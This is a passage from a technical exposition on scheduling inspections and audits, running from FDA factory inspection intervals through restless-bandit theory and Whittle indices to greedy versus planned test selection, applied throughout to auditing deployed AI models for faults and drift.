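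The two-detection result matters for interpreting the 42%. Researchers who develop planning methods made both comparisons, and the gap depends on how good the simple rules are. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou tuned at most six variables in each rule, and in the rules that used inspections, repairs depended on the damage seen at the latest inspection. A rule with the option of a second inspection might have narrowed the gap.

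### When to inspect a drug factory

The inspector of a structure usually works for its owner, who can order repairs. A regulator often cannot make the repairs itself, and its inspection may interrupt something the public needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with drug factories. The law used to require the FDA to inspect each factory at least every two years, which the agency struggled to do with limited resources. Congress removed the fixed interval in 2012, and the agency now relies on a risk score. The score includes a factory's compliance history and the time since its last inspection, but not how much a disruption would harm public health.

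Kosmas and Ergun (2023), in *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities*, worked out how the interval should depend on that harm. Their model uses the FDA's three inspection grades: no violations, violations that the factory may correct voluntarily, and violations serious enough for official action. Between inspections, a factory can only stay in its grade or get worse. It may also have a manufacturing failure or close for maintenance without warning. It must report either event, but the FDA learns nothing else about its condition until the next inspection.

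Kosmas and Ergun count each month of production as 1, subtract 5 for an unannounced closure, and subtract an amount they vary from 14 to 30 for a manufacturing failure. In their main example, a factory with no violations has an 8.75% chance each month of slipping to the middle grade. The monthly chance of a manufacturing failure is 4.5% in the middle grade and 17.5% in the worst. They assumed these rates rather than estimating them from FDA records.

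The FDA compares inspecting now with waiting one more month. Suppose a factory had no violations at its last inspection and a failure would cause harm valued at 18. In month 14, another month of production has an expected value of 0.94, allowing for possible disruption, and an expected harm of 0.91, so the FDA waits. In month 15, the expected value is 0.93 and the expected harm is 0.94, so it inspects.

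Kosmas and Ergun prove that this one-step comparison gives the best date as long as the risk of disruption never decreases between inspections. If waiting this month is not worthwhile, waiting in later months will not be either, so looking further ahead is unnecessary.

Kosmas and Ergun's calculation ends at the inspection, so it leaves out the later savings from a repair, which the greedy rule also missed in the two-period example. It also leaves out the price of an inspection, on the grounds that the FDA has already budgeted for it. In the model, the drawback of inspecting is that the FDA stops collecting the value of production, even if the factory passes. The recommended intervals are therefore a better guide to how the inspection date should shift than to how long the FDA should wait.

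The next table gives those intervals in months and the average value of production minus harm between inspections. The 19-month rule schedules an inspection just before the expected time of a disruption. The 24-month calendar matches the old legal minimum.

| Harm of a failure | Recommended interval | Value at that interval | 19-month rule | 24-month calendar | Never inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
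| 14 | 27 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 18 | 15 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 22 | 12 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 26 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| 30 | 8 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 | −3.0 |

At a harm of 14, the inspection date makes little difference. At 30, inspecting after eight months catches 88% of factories before a disruption, compared with 44% under the 19-month rule. Kosmas and Ergun report that the relative advantage of the recommended date grows quadratically with the harm, reaching 155% in the last row. Much of that growth occurs because the denominator, the value of the 19-month rule, shrinks, but the absolute gain also rises from 0.1 to 3.0.

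They also advise the FDA to estimate harm most carefully when the recommended interval is long, because long intervals are more sensitive to it. Raising the harm from 14 to 18 shortens the interval by 12 months, while raising it from 26 to 30 shortens it by only two. But at a harm of 14, every schedule in the table gives nearly the same value, so an error that moves the date a lot can still reduce the value very little. Careful estimates of harm therefore seem more useful for the dangerous factories.

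The 24-month calendar does badly in the comparison because it applies the same interval to every factory. Between inspections, the FDA learns only that no disruption has occurred, so it can calculate the next date on the day of the last inspection. A calendar with the right interval for each factory would therefore do as well as the better-performing policy.

The result of the last inspection should also affect the interval. If a failure costs 18, the last inspection put the factory in the middle grade, and nothing has been corrected since, the same comparison puts the next inspection in month 2 instead of month 15.

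### When an inspection may close the factory

Kosmas and Ergun then allow an inspection to force a closure. An inspection always closes a factory in the worst grade, has a 30% chance of closing one in the middle grade, and never closes one without violations. A forced closure carries a penalty of only 1, because the FDA knows about it in advance and can prepare for a shortage.

In the main example, this lengthens the interval from 27 to 31 months when the harm is 14 and has no effect when the harm is 22 or more. For a factory that deteriorates more slowly and has a harm of 18, the recommendation changes from inspecting in month 84 to never inspecting.

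The reason is that the monthly risk of disruption eventually levels off. A factory that has run for years without trouble is more likely to have stayed sound, which offsets some of the expected deterioration. In the main example, the chance of a manufacturing failure settles at about 6% a month. From then on, waiting is worthwhile either every month or never. For the slow factory, inspecting and waiting are almost equally good, so even a small penalty for a forced closure can make waiting the better choice. By waiting, the FDA postpones the penalty, and it never incurs it if a disruption comes first. In the simulation, never inspecting this factory gave 4.6% more value than inspecting it just before the expected time of a disruption.

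That result depends on the questionable assumption that a month of production is worth 1 in every grade, even when the violations are serious enough for the FDA to stop production. The total leaves out harm to patients from undetected bad drugs unless the cost of a later failure includes it. If the model also counted harm to patients for each month in the worst grade, inspection would look much better.

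An AI regulator could make the same mistake by counting only the harm of taking a model offline. If hospitals depend on a model that occasionally makes dangerous errors, the regulator has to weigh the harm of suddenly withdrawing it against the harm those errors do while it keeps running.

### When the deterioration rates are wrong

The planned schedules described so far used the correct deterioration rates. To test the effect of uncertain rates, Kosmas and Ergun randomly altered each simulated factory's rates but had the FDA keep the inspection dates calculated from the averages.

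Errors in the monthly probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly changed the results. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the 8.75% chance of leaving the best grade could easily be 5% or 13%, and the planned dates lost some of their advantage. At a harm of 14, never inspecting gave 4% more value than the planned date. Compared with the 19-month rule, the plan did 1% worse at a harm of 18 but still gave 71% more value at 30. The errors mattered less for factories that deteriorate quickly.

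Kosmas and Ergun suggest that simpler measures may work better than risk-based planning when a factory is less critical and its deterioration is poorly understood. This fits their results, but the errors in the test partly cancel out, because some factories deteriorate faster than the FDA expects and others more slowly. Long waits work better for the slow ones because they can produce for many years.

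Underestimating the chances of deterioration or disruption is more dangerous than overestimating them. Suppose every monthly chance in the main example is really twice what the FDA believes, and the penalty for a failure is 30. The FDA inspects in month 8 and expects a value of 4.8, but the true value is −2.7. The best date would be month 3, with a value of 2.5. Errors mattered far less in the interval formula for the interview agent because the loss from uncertainty grew steadily with time, whereas here the harm accelerates as factories slip from the middle grade to the worst.

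### What carries over to AI models

Engineers can use long failure records and physical laws of crack growth to estimate how fast a component deteriorates before they inspect it. No comparable law describes how an AI model's behaviour drifts in use. Even after 14 batches of audits, the highest plausible value for the interview agent's weekly drift was more than four times the lowest. A detailed plan based on the middle of that range could be further off than any case in Kosmas and Ergun's test. A planner needs a correct model to achieve the savings of 16% to 27% over equal intervals, so an AI auditor should expect less.

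Another difference is that cracks only grow, while the risk from an AI model may jump after an update and then fall as the developer fixes the first problems. Kosmas and Ergun's proof requires a risk that never falls between inspections. When risk can fall, looking only one month ahead can give the wrong answer. If waiting loses 0.5 in the month after an update but gains 0.4 in each of the next two months, a one-month calculation favours inspecting at once, even though waiting all three months gains 0.3 overall. An auditor should therefore recalculate the inspection date after every update and include any fixes the developer has already scheduled.

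Repairs to AI models are less reliable too. In the crack model, a repair returns the component to its initial condition, and the inspection calendar restarts. A developer who retrains an AI model to remove one fault may introduce another, so the auditor has to check the repair before treating the model as new. Reverting to an earlier version is the closest equivalent to restoring a component, but users may have changed how they use the model since that version was last deployed.

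Checking again before an expensive response applies better to AI models. A provider could confirm an automated alarm before withdrawing a model, as a bridge owner could reinspect a part before replacing it. However, Morato and colleagues assume that errors in repeated inspections of the same crack are independent. Running the same test questions through the same automated grader would probably repeat the original mistake, so the confirmation needs new test cases or a different kind of reviewer. If the suspected fault could do serious harm within days, the provider should restrict the model while it checks.

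## Many deployed models and few auditors

Most of the schedules so far were for a single model, structure or factory. A regulator or large company may be responsible for dozens of models and have the staff to audit only a few each month, so it has to choose which ones to audit as well as when. The models it doesn't audit keep changing in the meantime.

Operations researchers call this a *restless bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In the original bandit problem, a gambler plays one machine in each round, and the idle machines don't change. Gittins and Jones showed that the gambler can score each machine from its own state alone and play optimally by always choosing the machine with the highest score. Peter Whittle later let the idle machines change too. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the large literature that followed.

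The general problem is PSPACE-hard, like exact planning with a hidden state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved this even when every change of state is predictable. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2012) add in *On Optimality of Myopic Policy for Restless Multi-armed Bandit Problem* that deciding whether the best possible reward is above zero is just as hard, which rules out efficient approximation in general. The useful results therefore concern special cases, and in one of them the greedy rule is optimal.

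### When the greedy rule is optimal

The proof comes from radio engineering. *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access* (Ahmad, Liu and colleagues, 2008) models a user who can test one of N channels in each time slot and transmits if that channel is free. Each channel switches between free and busy independently of the others, and all channels have the same switching probabilities.

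Each model is either faulty or sound, and the auditor can run one exact audit per period. The auditor scores 1 whenever an audit finds a faulty model, for example because reviewers can then block its harmful outputs for that period. The audit does not fix the fault, just as catching a violation did not end the high-risk state in the misuse example.

Two rates describe how a model changes. Persistence, p₁₁, is the probability that a faulty model is still faulty one period later. Entry, p₀₁, is the probability that a sound model becomes faulty. If the auditor leaves a model alone, the probability ω that it is faulty becomes

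ω′ = p₀₁ + (p₁₁ − p₀₁)·ω

The greedy rule audits the model with the highest ω. Ahmad and colleagues prove that this is optimal for any number of models and periods, with or without discounting, if persistence is at least as high as entry, so that states tend to last. If entry is higher, so that states tend to alternate, the rule is still optimal for two or three models, but it can be suboptimal for four models without discounting. It is optimal for any number of models if each period counts at most half as much as the one before.

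### How the greedy rule becomes a rotation

Suppose persistence is 0.8 and entry is 0.2. A model just found faulty has a 0.8 probability of being faulty in the next period, the highest possible, so the auditor audits it again. A model just found sound has a 0.2 probability of being faulty, the lowest possible, so the auditor switches to another model.

The auditor leaves a model only after finding it sound. The model's probability of being faulty then rises from 0.2 to 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435 in the following periods, and levels off at 0.5. Once the auditor has audited every model, the one that has gone longest without an audit always has the highest probability of being faulty. Under the greedy rule, the auditor therefore rotates through the models in a fixed order, staying with a faulty model until it becomes sound.

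Zhao, Krishnamachari and Liu (2007), in *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access*, point out that an auditor who knows that persistence is higher than entry can follow this rotation without knowing either rate. Even a mistake about which is higher should do little harm, because it is most likely when the two rates are nearly equal, and then the choice of model hardly matters. The auditor needs a starting order and the latest result, but doesn't have to calculate beliefs.

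The rotation is still adaptive, because each result determines whether the auditor stays or moves. With these rates, a model is faulty half the time, so audits on a fixed calendar find a fault 50% of the time, whatever the order. The greedy rotation finds a fault in 65% of audits with two models and 71% with ten. By the theorem, no plan can do better. Adding models beyond ten barely helps, because after ten periods a model's probability of being faulty is within 0.003 of its ceiling of 0.5.

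### Why planning ahead adds nothing

Ahmad and colleagues work backwards from the last period, when the greedy rule is optimal because there are no later periods to consider. For an earlier period, they assume the auditor will be greedy from the next period on, and ask whether the auditor could gain by first auditing a model lower on the list. The expected number of finds is linear in each model's probability of being faulty, so they only need to compare two neighbours on the list, one certainly faulty and the other certainly sound.

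Auditing the faulty model first scores 1 immediately, while auditing the sound one first scores nothing but moves it to the back of the queue, so it won't waste an audit soon. The proof has to show that this improvement to the queue is worth at most 1.

Ahmad and colleagues imagine two auditors who go round the same circle of models, one place apart, and face the same faults as they come and go. Each auditor moves on only after finding a model sound. Until the auditor behind catches up, it has had no more sound results than the auditor ahead, so it has found at least as many faults. It catches up only by getting one more sound result than the other, at which point it has found exactly one fault fewer. After that, the two get identical results. Being one place ahead therefore never lets an auditor find more than one extra fault.

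The four-model counterexample has a persistence of 0.1 and an entry rate of 0.9. Four periods remain, and the models are faulty with probabilities 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Auditing the 0.99 model first, as the greedy rule requires, gives 2.401863 expected finds. Auditing the 0.98 model first and then following the greedy rule gives 2.402968.

The greedy rule does worse because a sound result is useful when states alternate. A model that is sound now will be faulty in the next period with probability 0.9. After a faulty result, no model has a probability above 0.124 of being faulty in the next period. The last three periods yield about 2.5 finds after a sound result and 1.4 after a faulty one. Choosing the third model reduces expected immediate finds by 0.01 but makes a sound result one percentage point more likely, which adds about 0.011 expected later finds.

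The loss is less than 0.05%. Zhao and colleagues report that such cases arise when entry exceeds persistence by almost 1, and that the loss tends to shrink over longer horizons. AI auditors can probably ignore this exception, because it requires models that switch between sound and faulty almost every month.

### Repairs, unequal stakes and missed faults

The assumption that an audit leaves the fault in place matters far more, because the owner of a faulty AI model will usually try to repair it. If repairs always work, a model is sound after every audit, whatever the audit found, so the auditor never has a reason to audit it again at the next step. The greedy rule then becomes a fixed schedule that audits all the models in turn.

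The theorem does not cover repairs, but for identical models the calendar is optimal in the long run. The probability of a fault rises with every period since the last audit. If one model waits 9 periods and another waits 11, giving both a wait of 10 replaces the second model's 11th period with a 10th period for the first, when a fault is less likely. Equal waits are therefore best, and an adaptive schedule can't improve on them because audit results don't help predict future faults. Niño-Mora's review describes a similar result by Kadota and colleagues for communication networks that have to keep information fresh. In symmetric networks, the greedy rule, which gives priority to the oldest information, is optimal.

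The rotation can also end when faults differ in how much harm they do. Suppose two models have the rates above, but a fault in the first does three times as much harm. The first model's expected harm never falls below 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, while the second's settles at 0.5 if nobody audits it, so the greedy rule eventually audits only the first. A regulator who finds this unacceptable has to set a minimum audit frequency for every model.

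Real audits also miss faults. Wang and colleagues report a condition under which the greedy rule stays optimal for identical models, provided that the auditor recognises false alarms before acting on them. The share of faults that an audit misses must be below

p₀₁(1 − p₁₁) / (p₁₁(1 − p₀₁))

which is 6.25% for rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Below that limit, a clean audit always brings the probability of a fault under 0.2, even if it was 0.8 before, so the model can safely go to the back of the queue. An audit that misses 10% of faults would bring it down only to 0.29. Such a model might deserve another look before some of the others, and the auditor has to calculate beliefs again.

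Wang and colleagues prove that the greedy rule is optimal for models with different rates, whatever the share of missed faults, if d, the amount by which persistence exceeds entry, is at most 0.5 in every model. The influence of a model's present state on its later states is multiplied by d each period, so one unit of belief now can affect later finds by at most d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d). When d is at most 0.5, this sum is at most 1 and can't outweigh the immediate gain. In the running example, d is 0.6 and the sum is 1.5, so the proof does not apply without discounting, although the greedy rule may still be optimal.

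The condition depends on the time between audit rounds. If d is 0.6 over one month, it is 0.36 over two months, which is well within the limit. The greedy rule is therefore safest when audits are infrequent relative to how fast the models change. This result still requires equal stakes and faults that audits leave in place. Using the rule also requires knowing each model's rates, because the simple rotation no longer works when the rates differ between models.

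Ahmad and colleagues prove their theorem for one audit per period, though Wang and colleagues cite a later extension to several. All these results also assume that the models change independently. If ten products use the same base model, a fault in one is a reason to audit the other nine, but auditing in rotation would not account for this.

### A price for each audit

When models differ, the auditor needs to compare the value of auditing each one, including the effects on future periods. Whittle's solution was to find the fee per audit at which the auditor would be indifferent between auditing a given model now and waiting. This fee is the model's *Whittle index*. It depends only on that model's rates and the auditor's current belief about it, so the auditor can calculate it without considering the other models. In each period, the auditor audits the k models with the highest indices.

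A small example with repairs shows the difference from the greedy rule. An auditor can audit one of two models each period. The first is faulty with probability 0.5 in each period, regardless of whether it was faulty in the period before. The second develops a fault with probability 0.1 per period, and the fault stays until an audit finds and repairs it. A faulty model causes a loss of 1 per period, but auditing it prevents that period's loss.

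The first model's index is always 0.5, because an audit helps only in the current period. For the second, let f(n) be the probability of a fault n periods after the last audit, and let λ be the price of an audit. Auditing every n periods costs [λ + f(1) + … + f(n − 1)]/n per period on average. This equals the cost of auditing every n + 1 periods when

λ = n·f(n) − [f(1) + … + f(n − 1)]

| Periods since the second model's last audit | Probability of a fault (greedy value) | Whittle index |
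|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 1.87 |

The greedy rule audits the second model only when the probability of a fault in it exceeds 0.5, which happens every seven periods. The model's index passes 0.5 after three periods, and auditing it every three periods gives an average loss of 0.263 per period, the lowest possible here. The greedy rule's average loss is 0.326, or 24% more, because, as in the two-period example, it ignores the later losses that a repair prevents.

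The indices can also help set the audit budget. If the lowest index among the audited models is usually well above the cost of one more audit, the organisation probably has too few auditors.

Whittle derived the index by relaxing the requirement of exactly k audits every period to an average of k per period. A single penalty per audit, the same for every model, enforces this average and lets the auditor solve each model's problem separately. The relaxed problem gives an upper bound on what any schedule with exactly k audits every period can achieve.

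A model has a Whittle index only if raising the price of an audit never makes the auditor switch from waiting to auditing. This condition fails for some restless bandits, and Whittle knew of no simple test for it. Liu and Zhao proved that it holds for two-state models with exact audits and derived a formula for the index. In *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback*, Niño-Mora (2026) studies audits that miss some faults but never report false ones. Earlier proofs for this case needed restrictive conditions, such as giving each period at most half the weight of the one before. Niño-Mora proves the required properties for part of the range of beliefs and tests the rest numerically. He found no violation in 30,184 combinations of rates, detection probability and discounting, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

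If all the models are identical and the index rises with the probability of a fault, it ranks them exactly as the greedy rule does, so both choose the same models to audit.

### How close the index comes to the best schedule

The index rule is not optimal in general. Whittle conjectured that its shortfall per model would vanish as the numbers of models and auditors grew in proportion. According to Niño-Mora's review, Weber and Weiss showed that this can fail. They also proved that it holds if the equations that approximate a very large population lead to the same stable balance from any starting point, but that condition is hard to check. Other index rules have firmer guarantees. Brown and Smith designed one whose total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of models, so the shortfall per model is ten times smaller with 10,000 models than with 100.

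Niño-Mora's 2026 study compares the index rule with simpler ones in 4,320 simulated cases. Each case has between 100 and 1,600 projects of two types, and the controller can check between 5% and 50% of them per period. In audit terms, each project is a deployed model, and an audit can detect its faults but does not repair them. The first type has rare, long-lasting faults that are harder to detect, and the second has brief faults that an audit nearly always detects.

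| Rule | Average shortfall from the upper bound | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle-type index | 14% | 6–39% |
| Greedy | 24% | 7–63% |
| Fixed rotation or random choice | Typically above 40% | – |

The index rule did best in 97% of cases. On average it found about 15% more than the greedy rule, and results ranged from 1% less to 69% more.

One of the simulated pairs shows why the greedy rule can do badly. The long-lasting faults begin with a probability of 1% per period and continue with a probability of 91%, and an audit detects 70% of them. An audit of such a model after a long gap has a 7% chance of finding a fault. For the other type, the chance never falls below about 9.5%. If there are enough models of that second type to fill the schedule, the greedy rule eventually stops auditing the first type. It then misses faults that last 11 periods on average and that it could have detected repeatedly.

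The fixed rotation in this comparison ignores all audit results, unlike the rotation of Zhao and colleagues. Results matter much less when audits lead to repairs, so the fixed rotation's poor performance here does not count against scheduling audits by calendar in that case.

The shortfalls probably exaggerate how far the index rule is from optimal. The upper bound allows more than k audits in some periods and fewer in others, which no real schedule can do. The simulations also stop after 300 periods, while the bound covers an unlimited future. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Niño-Mora uses, the missing periods carry about 5% of the total weight. Unless he corrected for this, the index rule's average shortfall is nearer 10% than 14%. The ranking of the rules does not change, because every simulation stops after the same number of periods.

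The shortfall was nearly the same with 100 projects (14.5%) as with 1,600 (14.4%), so Niño-Mora finds no sign that the index rule approaches the bound as the number of projects grows. The shortfall depended much more on capacity, averaging 30% when the controller could check 5% of the projects and 7% when it could check half. A regulator with few auditors thus has the most to gain from replacing the greedy rule with a better one, but the least assurance that the index rule is close to the best.

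An auditor also has to estimate the rates for each model, which the simple rotation does not require. Moderate errors in these estimates may do little harm. If the auditor in the two-model example believed that faults appeared in the second model with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, the index rule would audit it every five periods instead of every three. The average loss would rise from 0.263 to 0.281, still well below the 0.326 that the greedy rule gives with the correct rates.

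## Audits that are informative only in combination

A Whittle index values the audit of each model separately. This works only if the result of one audit doesn't affect the value of another, but it often does. The auditor may learn little from one result until they have a second to compare it with, or may be able to use it only to choose the next test. A greedy rule can assign such an audit no value, so an auditor who follows the rule may never run it.

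### Two tests that are worthless alone

Suppose a firm uses a model to screen job applicants, and an auditor submits the same application under a man's name and under a woman's name. The model has a fault exactly when the two decisions differ. Before testing, the auditor thinks the model is equally likely to accept or reject each version, independently of the other, so the probability of a fault is 0.5. Each test carries a loss of 1, and withdrawing a sound model or keeping a faulty one carries a loss of 10.

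| Tests run | Cost of tests | Expected loss from a wrong decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy rule) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After one test, the probability of a fault is still 0.5 whatever the result, so neither test has any value of information on its own. The greedy rule runs neither test, and its expected loss is 5. A plan that evaluates the tests together runs both, with a total loss of 2 from testing, and makes no mistakes. The greedy rule fails only at the first step, because if the auditor already had one result, the other test would have a value of 5 and the rule would run it.

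Looking two steps ahead solves this case, but larger combinations require looking further. If the fault depended on whether the model accepted an odd number of four applications, any three results would leave the probability of a fault at 0.5. All four tests would still be worth buying, since they would cost 4 in total and the expected loss without them would be 5, but a rule that looked only three steps ahead would select none.

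Results rarely cancel out so exactly. If the model accepts each version with probability 0.7, the probability of a fault starts at 0.42, and the first result moves it to 0.3 or 0.7. The first test is worth 1.2, so the greedy rule selects it and then selects the second, which is worth 3. If the acceptance probability is 0.6, the first test is worth only 0.8, so the greedy rule again selects neither test, although the pair would save 4.8 and cost 2.

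The simplest remedy is to treat the pair as one audit that uses 2 units of the budget and has a value of 5, so even a greedy rule selects it. An auditor can do this for comparisons known in advance but can't check every possible combination, since 20 tests form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

### When greedy selection is safe

Greedy selection has a guarantee when earlier results never raise the expected gain from a later test. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, made this condition precise. Let ψ be the results so far, and let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected gain from running test e next. The value of testing is *adaptive monotone* if no test ever has a negative expected gain:

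Δ(e | ψ) ≥ 0

It is *adaptive submodular* if a test's expected gain never rises as more results come in:

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains every result in ψ

The two-name example breaks the second condition, because the gain from the second test rises from 0 to 5.

If both conditions hold and the auditor can run k tests, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best adaptive plan with k tests. Because returns diminish, at any point adding all k tests of the best plan would gain at most k times as much as the best single next test. Each greedy choice therefore closes, on average, at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the greedy plan's value and the best plan's. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is 25% for two tests and approaches 1/e, or 37%, for many.

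For example, suppose an auditor can run two of three tests and wants to cover six kinds of misuse. The first test covers kinds 2 to 5, the second covers 1 to 3, and the third covers 4 to 6. A greedy auditor starts with the first test because it is the broadest. Either of the others then adds only one kind, for a total of five, while the second and third tests together cover all six. The auditor can bound this shortfall without knowing the best pair, because the best plan can exceed the current total by at most the sum of the k largest gains still available (here k = 2 and the sum is 1).

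An auditor who greedily runs twice as many tests gets at least 86% of what the best plan achieves with the original number. With only the original number of tests, the guarantee falls to 39% if estimates are so poor that each chosen test might have only half the expected gain of the best one.

The guarantee applies to the value of the tests before subtracting their cost. If the best plan uses eight tests that cost 1 each and produces a value of 10, its net gain is 2. A greedy plan that also uses eight tests but produces 63% of that value, or 6.3, has a net loss of 1.7.

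The guarantee also assumes that every test's result is fixed at the start and that testing only reveals it. Golovin and Krause note that their condition does not directly address problems in which a selection can change the hidden state, as it can in a general POMDP. Repairs and drift both change a deployed model's hidden state. The guarantee is therefore much better suited to choosing tests within one audit that lasts a few days than to choosing audit dates over a year.

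Greedy selection can still work when the condition fails. At an acceptance rate of 0.7 in the two-name example, the gain from the second test rises from 1.2 to 3, yet the greedy rule finds the best plan.

### Preparations that reveal nothing

Some steps in an audit produce no evidence. An auditor learns nothing about the model by negotiating access to a developer's logs, but may need that access to run a better test. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) studies this problem in automated science, where a laboratory may have to build an instrument before it can take the measurement it wants.

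Here, "myopic" describes any rule that scores an action only by its cost and the results it could lead to within a fixed number of steps, d. At equal cost, such a rule never scores a less informative action above a more informative one. It also ranks any action that gives some information within d steps above any action that gives none, regardless of cost. Choosing the test with the most expected information per unit of cost is the case d = 1. The definition excludes planners that separately value capabilities beyond the d-step horizon. It may also exclude a language model that scores proposals directly, because its scores could include a preference for building tools.

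Hassoon and Dredze prove that no fixed horizon is long enough. For any horizon d and any multiple, they can construct a problem in which every rule that looks d steps ahead costs at least that many times as much as the best plan. In this problem, the planner must answer a yes-or-no question with a given confidence. A weak test costs 1 and is right slightly more than half the time. An exact test also costs 1 but becomes available only after d + 1 preparatory steps. Within d steps, the preparations appear to add cost without any benefit, so the rule chooses the weak test and then faces the same choice again.

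Suppose an exact test requires two preparatory steps that cost 3 each, so that preparing and running it costs 7. A scheduler with a one-step horizon repeats a weak test instead. To reach 95% confidence, it needs about 3,300 repetitions if the weak test is right 51% of the time, and about 37 if it is right 60% of the time. At 75%, it needs fewer than six on average, which is cheaper than preparing. The short horizon is therefore expensive only when the available tests are poor.

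The guarantee for greedy selection does not apply here, because it assumes that every test is available from the start. The gain from preparing also rises, from zero for the early steps to a positive amount when the exact test becomes available.

In the experiments, a planner had to identify the function of a component deep inside a simulated circuit. It could measure the component properly only after building two tools that cost 3 each. With a budget of 30, the greedy rule built no tools and failed in all 100 runs. Hassoon and Dredze's planner included the cost of missing tools in its estimate of the remaining cost, and it succeeded in all 100 runs at an average cost of 9.2. When they strengthened the signal that reached the circuit's outer parts, the greedy rule's success rate rose from zero to 100%, and where it succeeded, it cost less than their planner.

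They also varied the horizon and the number of tools. A planner that looked H steps ahead succeeded only if it needed fewer than H tools. A general-purpose search that simulated random sequences of future actions also solved the problem, using 300 simulations per decision for two tools and 3,000 for five. The problem therefore doesn't require a specialised planner, but both successful methods relied on information about which tools unlock which tests.

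Hassoon and Dredze acknowledge that they designed these problems to make myopic rules fail and that they have not shown how often real research has this structure. The theorem also follows almost directly from the definition, since a rule that ranks every uninformative action last will not select a preparatory step if the test it enables lies beyond the rule's horizon. But needing to know which tools unlock which tests is a smaller obstacle in auditing than in science, because an auditor usually knows that reviewing logs requires access to them, while a scientist may not know which instrument would answer the question.

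### Results that show which test to run next

A result can also show where to look for the answer without revealing anything about the answer itself. This is studied in *active feature acquisition*, in which a program acquires measurements one at a time, such as medical tests for a patient, before making a prediction. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) describes a measurement that is unrelated to the answer but identifies which of the others is informative. A greedy rule gives this measurement no value because the rule counts only the immediate improvement in the prediction.

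Their constructed dataset Cube-NM has this structure. Each case has 50 measurements in five blocks. Only one block is informative about the answer, and five cheap indicators show which one. They cite a proof by Schütz and colleagues that, in a noise-free version where one purchase reveals the right block, a greedy policy needs 8.9 purchases on average for perfect accuracy. The best policy needs 3.25.

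Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani trained a policy on whole sequences of purchases and compared it with three greedy methods on four constructed and eight ordinary datasets. Higher scores below mean better predictive performance across a range of costs. A flexible budget lets a method spend more on difficult cases and less on easy ones.

| Datasets | Budget | Planned sequence | Greedy methods |
|---|---|---|---|
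| Constructed | Flexible | 0.894 | 0.583–0.664 |
| Constructed | Fixed for each case | 0.667 | 0.436–0.480 |
| Ordinary | Flexible | 0.705 | 0.675–0.682 |
| Ordinary | Fixed for each case | 0.689 | 0.671–0.686 |

On the ordinary datasets with a fixed budget, planning ahead gained almost nothing, and a greedy method did better on three of the eight. The larger gain with a flexible budget may come partly from better stopping, because the planned policy learned when to stop, while two of the greedy methods used a confidence threshold that the researchers added for the comparison.

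The greedy methods differ from the planned policy in other ways too, and two of them ignore prices. In the diabetes data, the planned policy asks for a patient's age first and orders a triglyceride test only for some patients. One of the greedy methods that ignore prices orders that test immediately. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani explain such differences by saying that the initial measurements have no immediate predictive value, which is implausible for age and diabetes. The greedy method may have started with the test because it couldn't consider that age is cheaper. It also scored slightly higher than the planned policy on this dataset, with both kinds of budget.

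Feng, Li and Li (2026), in *BRiG-AFA*, made a cleaner comparison. They trained a separate network for each number of remaining purchases, working backwards as in the Bellman equation. Their greedy version is identical except that it uses the network for one remaining purchase at every step. The table gives the accuracy gain from planning ahead, in percentage points.

| Purchases allowed | Constructed data | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | MiniBooNE (50 measurements per case) |
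|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.8 | +4.1 | −0.8 |
| 4 | – | +10.2 | −1.0 |
| 8 | +0.8 | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| 16 | – | +0.2 | +0.9 |

On the constructed data and the clothing pictures, planning helps most when the budget is large enough to act on the first results but too small to measure nearly everything. The gain of 10.2 points is the strongest evidence here that planning can help on data not designed to require it. However, the greedy version was a weak baseline. Averaged over five budgets, it classified 52.6% of the pictures correctly, compared with 52.4% for choosing pixels at random.

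On MiniBooNE, planning did slightly worse with small budgets. Feng and colleagues suggest that errors can accumulate because each network learns from the previous network's estimates. They ran only three repetitions on this dataset, so the differences of about one point are uncertain.

Grouping tests into a fixed bundle solved the two-name example, but it works less well when the first result should determine the next test. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani also tested a method that rates each set of measurements as if it would take all of them regardless of the results. With a flexible budget, this method scored 0.55 on one version of Cube-NM, compared with 0.995 for the planned policy. Part of that gap may arise because the method estimates a set's value from similar past cases.

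### Scheduling audits that depend on each other

All three studies examine how to choose which test to run on a system that stays the same between tests. A patient's measurements have the same values whatever order they are taken in, and a tool remains available once someone has built it. An auditor who schedules tests over time also has to account for results going out of date and some opportunities to test disappearing.

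In the two-name example, suppose the auditor can't run both tests at once, and the model's decision on the first application flips with probability 0.1 each month. If the second test follows a month later, the auditor is wrong 10% of the time, and the total expected cost is 3. With a gap of four months, the cost is 4.95, just under the 5 for not testing. With a gap of five months, it is 5.36, so running neither test is better. An auditor should therefore schedule such tests as a pair, close together.

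Auditors often pair a baseline audit before an update with another audit after it. Suppose models of a certain type differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1, the update changes quality by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each audit has a standard error of 0.1. The baseline alone provides no information about the update's effect. The later audit alone removes only 8% of the uncertainty about that effect, measured as variance, because a poor score may mean the model was already poor before the update. The two audits together remove 82%.

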